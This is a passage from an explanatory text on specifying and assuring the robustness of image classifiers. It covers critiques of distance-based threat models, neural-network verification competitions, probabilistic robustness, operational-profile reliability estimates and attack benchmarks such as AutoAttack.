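Gilmer and colleagues object that a distance limit describes no real attacker. They surveyed defences against small perturbations and found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image from the data, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the network errs. Many of these papers claimed to improve security. The critics asked which attackers would have to obey such rules, and sorted the possibilities into five "action spaces":

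| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both cameras and guards |
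| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Suppose someone streams a boxing match to people who haven't paid, and an automated system compares streams with the copyrighted original. The pirate has to alter the video enough to escape detection but leave it worth watching. The changes don't need to be hidden, because viewers want to see the match and will put up with odd cropping or a thick border. Pirates already make such changes, sometimes by filming a television screen. A guarantee covering changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value would be of little use against them.

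The critics then reviewed the motivating examples in defence papers. The most common was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. This attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind sometimes knocks signs over too, so the car has to cope with a missing sign even if nobody attacks it.

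They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier by raising the error rate on such images.

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a distance guarantee protects a network against a less restricted attacker. They used the best defended network for MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. When they changed only background pixels, but by any amount, every attack succeeded, though the digits were still easy to read. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts.

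The critics demand that anyone who claims to improve security state the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions, and motivate them with at least one real system, preferably one that people already attack. They say researchers who can't do this should present their work as a contribution to machine learning and drop the security claim. They also suggest holding back whole families of content-preserving changes during training, then testing whether the network withstands them.

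Goodfellow disagreed with the other authors on one point, their view that a network with more errors on ordinary data should be easier to attack. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and that the right balance between accuracy on ordinary data and resistance to attack depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network made more errors on ordinary data and was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

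The critique is weakest on what should replace the norm ball. It concedes that no obvious function can determine whether a change preserves content, so a requirement to withstand content-preserving changes has no automatic test. It also describes its scenarios as sketches, and although it had found no case that requires indistinguishable changes as of 2018, that doesn't prove none exists. Still, its argument about stop signs is hard to answer. A carmaker who takes it seriously would add stickers, dirt and fallen signs to the set of changes a network must withstand before worrying about pixel changes of up to 8/255.

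### Changes that alter the true class

Tramèr and colleagues raise a different objection, that a distance limit can require the wrong answer. They studied inputs altered so that the true class changes but the network's label doesn't, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust network still labels it a 3.

Suppose an image x₁ shows the same digit as x but is further from x than another image, x₂, which shows a different digit. Then no value of ε prevents errors on both x₁ and x₂. If ε is too small to include x₁, the requirement allows the network to misclassify x₁, but if ε is large enough to include x₁, it also includes x₂, and the requirement forces the network to misclassify x₂.

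A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, copying the label of the nearest labelled image would classify any new image correctly.

To test this on MNIST, the researchers took each image, searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as a set limit on changes allowed. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.4, the automated method succeeded for 37% of images and the hand-made changes for 88%.

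They then tested the altered digits on a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. On the automated examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even on images that people now read differently.

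Training for robustness made networks worse at classifying images that had been altered enough to change people's answers. On the automatically generated examples of this kind, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the most robust networks. Shifting and rotating the training images reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

The experiment allowed pixel changes of up to 0.4, or 102 steps out of 255. This is nearly thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and can turn black into a medium-dark grey. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could withstand such large changes. The logical argument applies to any image collection, but the experiment doesn't show that changes as small as 8/255 can alter an image's true class.

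### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found evidence that some do. They wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 70% when ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. They trained networks of many sizes on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training, and fitted a formula for the remaining loss, a measure of error:

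L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but not E. The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with ideal training images. The researchers' best network reached 74%, and they estimated that matching human performance through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

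The team then looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that attacks had caused their best network to misclassify. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 tried to label them. On average, the people's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. Some no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the image look so much like something else that most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

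The team estimated average human accuracy on the full attacked test set at 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. This agreement is only limited support for the prediction, because the estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, and so depends partly on the network's own score. The three raters, all from the research team, are also a very small sample. But if even some of the 727 images are invalid, a standard of 100% robust accuracy on this test would require networks to contradict what people see.

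Newer evidence at the same budget is anecdotal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture where the audience saw two images that an attack had altered by at most 8/255. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a larger experiment with larger changes, reported in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The changes had a Euclidean size of up to 30, equivalent to moving every number in the image by about 20 steps out of 255. Random changes of this size hardly affected people's answers, and neither did changes designed to fool an ordinary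 network. But when the changes were designed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. The effect of a change on people therefore depends on its direction as well as its size, whereas a ball limits only size.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures outside the ball. Each picture made two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagree, for example over whether it showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people chose between the same two labels. On the pictures designed to make them disagree, the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

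The average over all four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks always disagreed and so exactly one of them matched each human answer. But each of the four scored near 50%, whereas a network that saw as people do would have scored about 86%. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did no better. The results are consistent with the networks meeting their requirement, which covered only images close to natural photographs, but they show that such a requirement guarantees little about other images that people can still recognise.

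### Weather, cameras and hospitals

Many of the input changes that a network meets in use are not caused by an attacker. Drenkow and colleagues group these changes by where they arise as a scene becomes an image. Weather, lighting and objects that block the view come from the environment, noise and lens distortion from the sensor, and compression from later processing. They also distinguish rare conditions from changes in which images are likely. Snow in Florida is rare, but a sign classifier's specification may already cover such conditions. Moving the car to a country with different signs is an example of the second kind of change.

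No single distance covers all the input changes a network must withstand. If stronger sunlight raises every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 30 steps, the picture only gets brighter, but the maximum change is nearly four times the usual budget and the Euclidean change is about 6.5, thirteen times its budget. A ball large enough to include this change would also include changes that turn one object into another. Rotation has a similar problem, because the rotated versions of an image don't form a ball around it.

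Engineers can sometimes limit the cause of a change instead of the change in the pixels. Mangal and colleagues point to work that bounds the angle of a rotation, so that the requirement covers every rotation up to, say, five degrees. This works for changes that a formula can generate. Fog needs a simulation, which may not resemble real fog. A change of hospital is harder still to specify, because the new patients have no counterparts in the old data. The tuberculosis network described earlier lost accuracy on images from another institution, and those images had no originals from which to measure a distance.

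Against an attacker, a network has to withstand the worst change in the set. For natural corruptions such as blur and noise, RobustBench instead reports accuracy averaged over types and severities, since nobody chooses these corruptions to cause an error. A network can have a high average and still fail completely in one condition, so a safety requirement would need a separate limit for each.

### The case for keeping the ball

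Defenders of distance limits accept much of this. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) agree that small changes are a very limited model of real threats, but argue that a network that fails on them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Mangal and colleagues likewise treat robustness to small changes as a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses.

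Their other argument is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can write a formula for "means the same to a person". A second network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once, and any guarantee would depend on the second network's accuracy. People could judge instead. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework in which participants rate how heavily modified images look when an attack has no distance limit. This works for testing hundreds of images, but it can't support a proof about every image in a set.

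Robustness within the ε-ball is necessary only under two conditions. First, ε must be small enough that no change within the ball alters the true class. Mangal and colleagues' own guarantee assumes this for every natural image. The altered digits break that assumption at 0.4, and the 727 invalid images suggest that it sometimes fails at 8/255. Second, the attacker must be able to change individual pixels. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't control the camera's image that precisely, so a network could fail inside the ball and still be safe from that person. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this objection, that the requirement is too strong in one respect and too weak in another.

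The argument from precision is more convincing, because an experiment can refute a claim about a stated distance and budget. Fort, for example, checked the code behind a reported attack on a defence and found that changes meant to stay within 8/255 had accumulated to as much as 160/255. The researchers who reported the attack accepted the correction. If the limit had been something like "still looks like a house", the two sides could have kept disagreeing about whether the attack exceeded it.

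A precise standard also makes methods comparable, but only at the budget tested. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that the relative robustness of two defences can change with the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that 12 of 22 recent conference papers gave results for just one budget, and recommends plotting robustness across the whole range of budgets. A buyer could then read off the robustness at the budget that suits the application, though someone would still have to justify that budget.

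## Proof, failure probability and how much assurance is possible

Choosing a budget determines which changes a network must withstand, but not how sure anyone can be that it does. A successful attack shows that the network can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attack was weak. Formal verification aims to prove that no change within the budget causes a failure. Statistical methods aim only to estimate how often the network fails.

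### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. For a stop sign, the set could be every image within 2/255 of one photograph, and the condition could be that "stop" gets the highest score. The verifier finds a counterexample (an image in the set that breaks the condition), proves that there is none, or runs out of time.

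Trying every image is hopeless. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image may stay put or move one step up or down, the number of possible versions already has 1,466 digits. Verifiers therefore calculate with whole ranges of values. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, anywhere between −1 and 1, two neurons a and b, and an output y that must stay above zero:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = 1.5 − a − b.

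Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which does not prove the rule. This bound is too low because a and b can never both be 1. Straight lines give tighter bounds that depend on x. Over the whole range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1, so y ≥ 0.5 and the rule holds. In linear bound propagation, a verifier carries such lines through every layer of a network.

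In larger networks even the lines are often too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. In this example, it could treat negative and positive x separately. In each half, one neuron is always 0, so even the simplest calculation gives y ≥ 0.5. But each split can double the number of cases, and a network may have thousands of neurons to split on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

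### Rules for avoiding a mid-air collision

The standard success story is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its experimental neural version consists of 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Every network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe that aircraft's position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

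Every input is a physical quantity, so engineers can write rules about it. One rule is that the network must not answer "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, with numerical ranges for "straight ahead" and "approaching". Katz and colleagues published ten such rules in 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 verification tasks. Some originally took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

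A counterexample here is useful to an engineer because it specifies an encounter between two aircraft in which the network breaks the rule. The 139 proofs cover every encounter in the stated ranges, including those no tester would have thought of. They don't prove that the aircraft will avoid each other, because that also depends on how each aircraft moves after the network gives its advice, which the ten rules don't cover.

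### Images in the 2026 competition

With images, the inputs are pixels and the usual rule is that the label must not change within a budget. The competition, which has run every year since 2020, had 13 tools and 30 sets of tasks in 2026. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets. These are the best results by a single tool on some of the 2026 sets:

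| Set | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Hard cases from networks trained for provability | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| German traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The percentages in such a table are weak evidence about ordinary images, because the people who propose the sets choose how hard they are. For both sets of photographs, they left out images that a simple method could already verify. The overall winner, the tool α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the main track's 3,373 tasks, but nearly a third of the tasks came from one set with very small networks.

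The traffic-sign set comes closest to the carmaker's problem, and no tool proved any of its cases. The networks were compact, with internal values mostly limited to +1 and −1, and the budgets ranged from 1 to 15, apparently in pixel steps out of 255. The set had only three images per network, so it is weak evidence about sign readers in general.

Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers accuracy. Kaulen, who proposed the set of hard cases, trained its six networks this way. One of them classified 57% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35% at the usual budget of 8/255. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy at the same budget, but that figure comes from attacks rather than proofs.

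Unfinished runs also make networks harder to compare. At a budget of 2/255, the verifier proved robustness on 66% of test images for one network and ran out of time on 7%. For a wider version of the network, it proved robustness on 60% and ran out of time on 14%. The true share is therefore between 66% and 73% for the first network and between 60% and 75% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite having fewer proofs.

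A verifier is software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An early version of one tool did so 955 times, another tool 94 times, and α,β-CROWN once, on a set in which the proposers had hidden counterexamples. On a set of small vision transformers, one tool reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The proposers had removed images for which they could find an adversarial example, so a tool could report false proofs there without anyone noticing. The tool that reported 200 proofs gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere, which makes its perfect score hard to accept.

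The organisers' long-term remedy is to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. Such proofs matter more as verifiers become easier to write. Two people built Vibecheck, the second-place tool, in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, and it had no recorded wrong verdicts.

### Properties that engineers can write down

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the properties that researchers had tried to verify. Several have exact definitions:

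- Input-output relations: if the input meets condition P, the output meets condition Q. The ACAS Xu rules have this form.
- Monotonicity: raising one input never lowers the output. A loan applicant with a higher income, for example, should not do worse than an otherwise identical applicant.
- Semantic invariance: the answer "car" stays the same when the car appears elsewhere in the picture or at another size.
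- Robustness, either around one given input or around all of them.
- Fairness: in one version, the probability of getting a loan does not depend on a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity.

The survey puts perception on the other side of the line. Where a network imitates human perception, as when it finds pedestrians in a photograph, Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification very hard and perhaps impossible to write. The system around the network is easier. An automatic emergency brake should keep the car more than some distance Δ from any obstacle whenever the car is moving, which engineers can write in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

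G [car moving ⇒ distance(car, obstacle) > Δ],

where G means "at all times". This rule refers to metres instead of pixels, and it ignores misclassifications that don't affect braking.

A proof about the car, however, needs a model of the car, the road and the camera, as well as a rule for the network that guarantees the car will obey its own rule. Seshia's team had derived constraints on the network's inputs from the braking rule, but these helped the team decide where to look for counterexamples and did not specify how the network should behave. The survey suggests describing a scene by meaningful features, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and requiring similar scenes to produce similar answers. A rendering program would turn each description into an image. The proof would then be about rendered images, so someone would have to show that the camera's images resemble them.

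Some verifiers already attempt a version of this. One competition set concerns a camera on an indoor robot, using images computed from detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 tasks and proved 93. But the tasks covered only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than a robot's movement between one picture and the next.

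A proof is therefore no more useful than its specification. The digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a valid proof of robustness and still gave the wrong answer on digits that people could read. A faulty specification can also produce counterexamples that don't reveal a fault in the network. In 2026 the competition introduced a specification language for properties that compare several runs of one network, such as monotonicity. Tools found counterexamples in all 50 tasks of a new monotonicity set for the ACAS Xu networks. These results don't show whether the networks are at fault or the rule is too strict for collision avoidance, where a small change in geometry can make a left turn better than a right one.

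### Counting failures instead of forbidding them

Suppose that one perturbation in 10,000 makes a network misread a stop sign. A worst-case requirement counts this as a failure, and it would give the same verdict if 9,000 in 10,000 did so. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that leave the answer correct:

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ).

Here x is the image, y is its true label and δ is a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. For the stop sign, PR is 0.9999. ISO's series on neural-network robustness covers formal and statistical methods in separate parts, and the choice between them affects what it means for a network to pass.

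Proponents of tolerating some failures argue that the worst-case standard is too strict for everyday disturbances. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite a finding that, for more than 90% of its inputs, a well-trained ImageNet classifier failed on some image within a distance of 2/255. A raindrop on the lens changes the image by more than that, so a test that allows no failures can't distinguish a network that copes with rain from one that doesn't. They propose that a network pass if the share of perturbations that cause failure is below a user-set tolerance t. The user can also list several acceptable answers, since a car that mistakes another car for a lorry will still avoid it.

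This makes verification a sampling problem, like an opinion poll. The tester draws N random perturbations and compares the share of correct answers with a pass mark. Huang and colleagues require N to exceed 9(1 − t)/t, which is about 90,000 perturbations for a tolerance t of one in 10,000. The method's main advantage over proof is that N doesn't grow with the size of the image or the network, and running a network 90,000 times is quick.

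The pass mark must be slightly stricter than 1 − t, because a bad network can pass on a lucky sample. The paper's formula for this margin mistakenly uses t(1 − t), the variance of a single trial, instead of the standard deviation √(t(1 − t)). With a tolerance t of 1%, this makes the margin a tenth of what it should be, and a network exactly at the limit would pass about 43% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The formula is easy to correct, but a standard that used it as printed would let many networks pass by mistake.

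The score also depends on the chosen distribution of perturbations. Most studies draw each pixel change independently and uniformly from within the budget. This produces noise that looks like the grain in a night photograph, and a network that performs well on it may still fail on images taken in fog.

### PRBench's results

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, the first benchmark for training methods that aim at probabilistic robustness. They trained 229 models on seven image collections, using ten network designs and 13 training methods, and measured accuracy on ordinary images, attacked images and images with random noise. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18, a common network design, on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. A noise limit of 0.03 is close to the usual budget of 8/255, and 0.12 is about four times that budget.

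| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

The standard network fails on every image under attack but withstands nearly 98% of small random perturbations. Training with random noise raises the probabilistic score but doesn't help against the attack. Adversarial training improves both, although it was designed only to resist attacks. The hybrid method, which looks for adversarial examples surrounded by other adversarial examples, does about as well but takes more than five times as long to train. Zhang and colleagues cautiously conclude that there may be little practical need for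 training methods aimed only at probabilistic robustness.

That conclusion depends on PRBench computing probabilistic robustness only for images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The team argues, reasonably, that sticking to a wrong answer is no virtue. But a driver also suffers from the errors the network makes without noise. Multiplying the two columns gives the chance that a random test image, with random noise, gets the right label (leaving aside mistakes that noise happens to correct). With noise up to 0.03, this is 92.6% for the standard network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. With noise up to 0.12, the figures are 44.6% and 79.5%. Adversarial training therefore improves accuracy under random noise only when the noise is fairly strong.

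The benchmark also reports that adversarially trained networks lose more performance between training and test images. A larger drop is plausible, but the figures don't fit the stated definition, because a network that scores 99.6% on test images can't have scored 11.4 points higher on its training images. The team presumably counted misclassified images in this comparison but not elsewhere.

### From robustness to a failure rate

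Probabilistic robustness describes the neighbourhood of one image. A reliability figure has to cover all the inputs a system meets, in the proportions in which it meets them. Software engineers call that distribution the operational profile. Suppose that a sign reader fails on 0.1% of signs in clear weather, 1% in rain and 10% in snow. If 70% of signs appear in clear weather, 25% in rain and 5% in snow, the overall failure rate is

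0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0082,

or 0.82%, and snow causes three-fifths of the failures. In a country where the proportions are 60%, 20% and 20%, the same network fails on 2.26% of signs.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, apply the same sum to much smaller pieces of the input space. Their main example comes from a challenge by the train maker Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square, each with one of two labels, which could stand for red and green lights. The method has five steps:

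1. Cut the square into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same true label. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the team used 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell. The team placed a smooth bump on every recorded point and added the bumps up.
3. Give each cell a true label. If it contains labelled points, it takes their label. If it is empty, the network classifies random points in it and the majority answer counts as true. If it contains conflicting labels, the method assumes that the network always fails there.
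4. Classify random points in each cell and record the share λᵢ that the network gets wrong.
5. Multiply each λᵢ by the cell's probability and add up the results. The total is the probability of misclassifying the next input.

The estimated failure rate was 0.49%. The network's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, nearly four times as high. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness. This explanation is unsatisfying because the method assumes that the data are a random sample from the operational profile, which would already make the test error a fair estimate of the failure rate. On another artificial dataset the gap was almost tenfold. The third step of the method is a likely cause. In an empty cell, it takes the network's most common prediction as the true label, so a cell where the network is consistently wrong counts as reliable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge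 the weakness and suggest that people label the worst regions.

The reported confidence limit is also doubtful. At 97.5% confidence, the paper puts the failure rate below 0.4899%, which is barely above its estimate. But its formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and with the variance in its table, that gives a limit of about 0.9%. Either the table labels the standard deviation as a variance or the reported limit is too low.

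The profile can come from logs of earlier products, simulation, experts' estimates or data that the system collects in service. It needs no labels, which makes it much cheaper than test data. A carmaker could record images from the cameras in its existing cars without paying anyone to label the signs in them. Training data are usually a poor substitute, because developers balance them so that the network learns rare classes as well as common ones. The profile also changes, for example when a car goes on sale in another country, and the failure rate then needs recalculating.

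The full method is impractical for photographs. Dividing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into only two ranges produces so many cells that their count is 925 digits long. The team instead used a second network to compress each image to 16 numbers, divided up that smaller space and tested only the 23,000 most probable cells. At nearly seven seconds per cell, this takes about 43 hours. The estimated failure rate was 23%, compared with a test error of 8.5%, and the team gave no confidence limit. The estimate depends on how well the second network preserves what matters in an image, so it is more a demonstration than a figure a regulator could use.

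### Three billion hours

Direct testing avoids these assumptions but takes a long time. The electronic part needed three million failure-free hours to support a rate below one failure per million hours. Similarly, after n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So a perfect score on 10,000 images supports a claim of no more than about three errors per 10,000.

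Showing that the imaginary sign reader, which passes 30 signs an hour, meets the lowest integrity level takes nine million independent readings without a dangerous error. Testing to aviation's figure of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying non-stop would need 342 years. A million cars could complete the test in four months, but the public would be riding in them before the evidence existed. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from three billion hours to about 4.7 billion, and retraining the network restarts the count.

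Current networks may be so far from such targets that the length of the test does not matter. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared the best image classifiers of the time with the failure rates that safety standards use. The classifiers' first answer was wrong for more than one ImageNet picture in ten. A system that classifies ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach one failure per thousand hours, the loosest rate that Lohn lists for aviation. Lohn concluded that AI's reliability is a more immediate problem than how to test it.

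The comparison is harsh in two respects. It counts every misclassified frame as a system failure, although a car can combine several frames of the same sign. It also applies integrity levels to a component, when they are meant for functions, which may be more reliable than their parts. Lohn notes that under the car industry's standard, engineers can build a function at the highest level from two independent components at a middle level. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because two networks trained on the same photographs may well fail on the same signs.

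### The objection from ordinary software

Nobody can test conventional software for three billion hours either. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing can establish the failure rates that aviation requires. Running several independently written versions of a program doesn't help, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing. The same year, Littlewood and Strigini described a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers start with almost no knowledge of the failure rate and a program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it survives the next 1,000 hours is only about one half.

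Lohn cites two standards on this point. According to the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers can't quantify software errors the way they quantify random hardware failures, and a US military standard contains a similar warning about single software functions. So if a missing failure rate discredits robustness standards for deep networks, it also discredits the software in modern airliners. The complaint that deep networks lack a proper reliability target would then depend on comparing them with valves and radar parts, when the fair comparison is with other software.

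This objection succeeds against anyone who demands a tested figure of 10⁻⁹ from a neural network. It is less successful as a defence of existing robustness standards, because conventional software has a substitute for the missing number that deep networks lack. Engineers trace each written requirement to the code that carries it out, and they review and test the code against it. In Lohn's example of automatic braking, the designer of ordinary software decides in advance how the brakes respond to each radar reading, and a reviewer can check that decision in the code. A learned model lacks such a design, as the DENSO researchers pointed out, so its response to a new situation appears only in use, after certification.

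How much this matters depends on the network. ACAS Xu has written rules and proofs, which provide part of the assurance available for conventional software and, for the inputs those rules cover, stronger evidence than testing. A pedestrian detector has neither, but its developers can still use testing to support a modest claim. If the test demands are independent and match the operational profile, 30,000 without a failure support a failure rate below one in 10,000. The developers can then design the rest of the car to provide the remaining risk reduction, as pressure vessel designers do when they add a second valve.

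### Why an attacker is different

All of these statistics assume that inputs arrive by chance. That is a reasonable assumption about the conditions in which a pressure valve sticks, but an attacker deliberately searches for the one perturbation in 10,000 that makes a network misread a stop sign. Random guessing would find it after about 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can calculate which pixel changes increase the network's error usually needs far fewer, and can then reuse the result. Against that attacker the relevant robustness is 0, whatever the result of random sampling. In PRBench, the network trained with noise withstood 99.1% of random perturbations but none of the attacks.

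Copies of a network make this worse. Random failures are unlikely to hit many cars in a fleet at once, but if every car runs the same network, an altered sign that fools one can fool all of them. Redundant copies then give no protection, and the 3/n rule's assumption of independent trials no longer holds.

Huang and colleagues limit their method to perturbations that no attacker has crafted. In principle an engineer could add attacks to the operational profile, but would have to estimate the probability of an attack. Past frequencies are a poor guide to that, because attackers change their behaviour when they learn which weaknesses a defence leaves open. Where tampering is plausible, a requirement needs both a failure rate over the operational profile and a worst-case result against a stated threat model. Proofs can supply the worst-case result for small networks and small perturbation budgets.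 For larger ones, developers have to rely on the attacks that testers have tried so far.

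## Standard benchmarks for image classifiers under attack

When a network is too large to verify, the evidence that it is robust is only as strong as the attacks it has been tested against. If every research team picks its own attacks, nobody can tell whether a high score comes from a robust network or weak attacks. Benchmarks make networks comparable by running the same attacks on all of them, although a high score can still mean that those attacks were too weak.

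### From attacks to a score

To score a network, a tester chooses a set of labelled images, a way to measure changes to an image, and a limit on the size of those changes, then runs several attacks on each image. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly both without an attack and under every attack.

Suppose that of 100 images, 70 survive one attack and 65 survive another, but only 60 survive both. The score is 60%. Reporting 65%, the lower of the two results, would count five images as safe although the other attack broke them. The average, 67.5%, would be even more misleading, because a real attacker can try both attacks and keep whichever works. Croce and colleagues list averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

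Testers save time by running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. Suppose the first attack breaks 30 of 100 images. The tester then runs the second only on the other 70, where it breaks ten more. An extra attack can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

### Masked gradients

Projected gradient descent and most other attacks follow the network's gradient, the direction of pixel changes in which the error grows fastest. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes just one step in roughly that direction. Such attacks fail if the gradient is useless. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network processes it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them with another search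 method.

Researchers call this gradient masking. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), many early defences relied on it, and their reported robustness did not hold up against the stronger attacks Athalye and colleagues described in 2018.

The gap between reported and actual robustness can be large. The 2020 defence k-winners-take-all passes on only the strongest signals in each layer. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues measured 18.5% with a standard set of attacks, and 7.4% when they started one of those attacks from 30 random points instead of one.

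### AutoAttack and the entry rules of RobustBench

That standard set was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 as a fixed test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. Projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, which tries to increase the error measure that developers normally use in training.
2. The same method with a different error measure, which stays the same if someone multiplies all the network's scores by a constant.
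3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong class.
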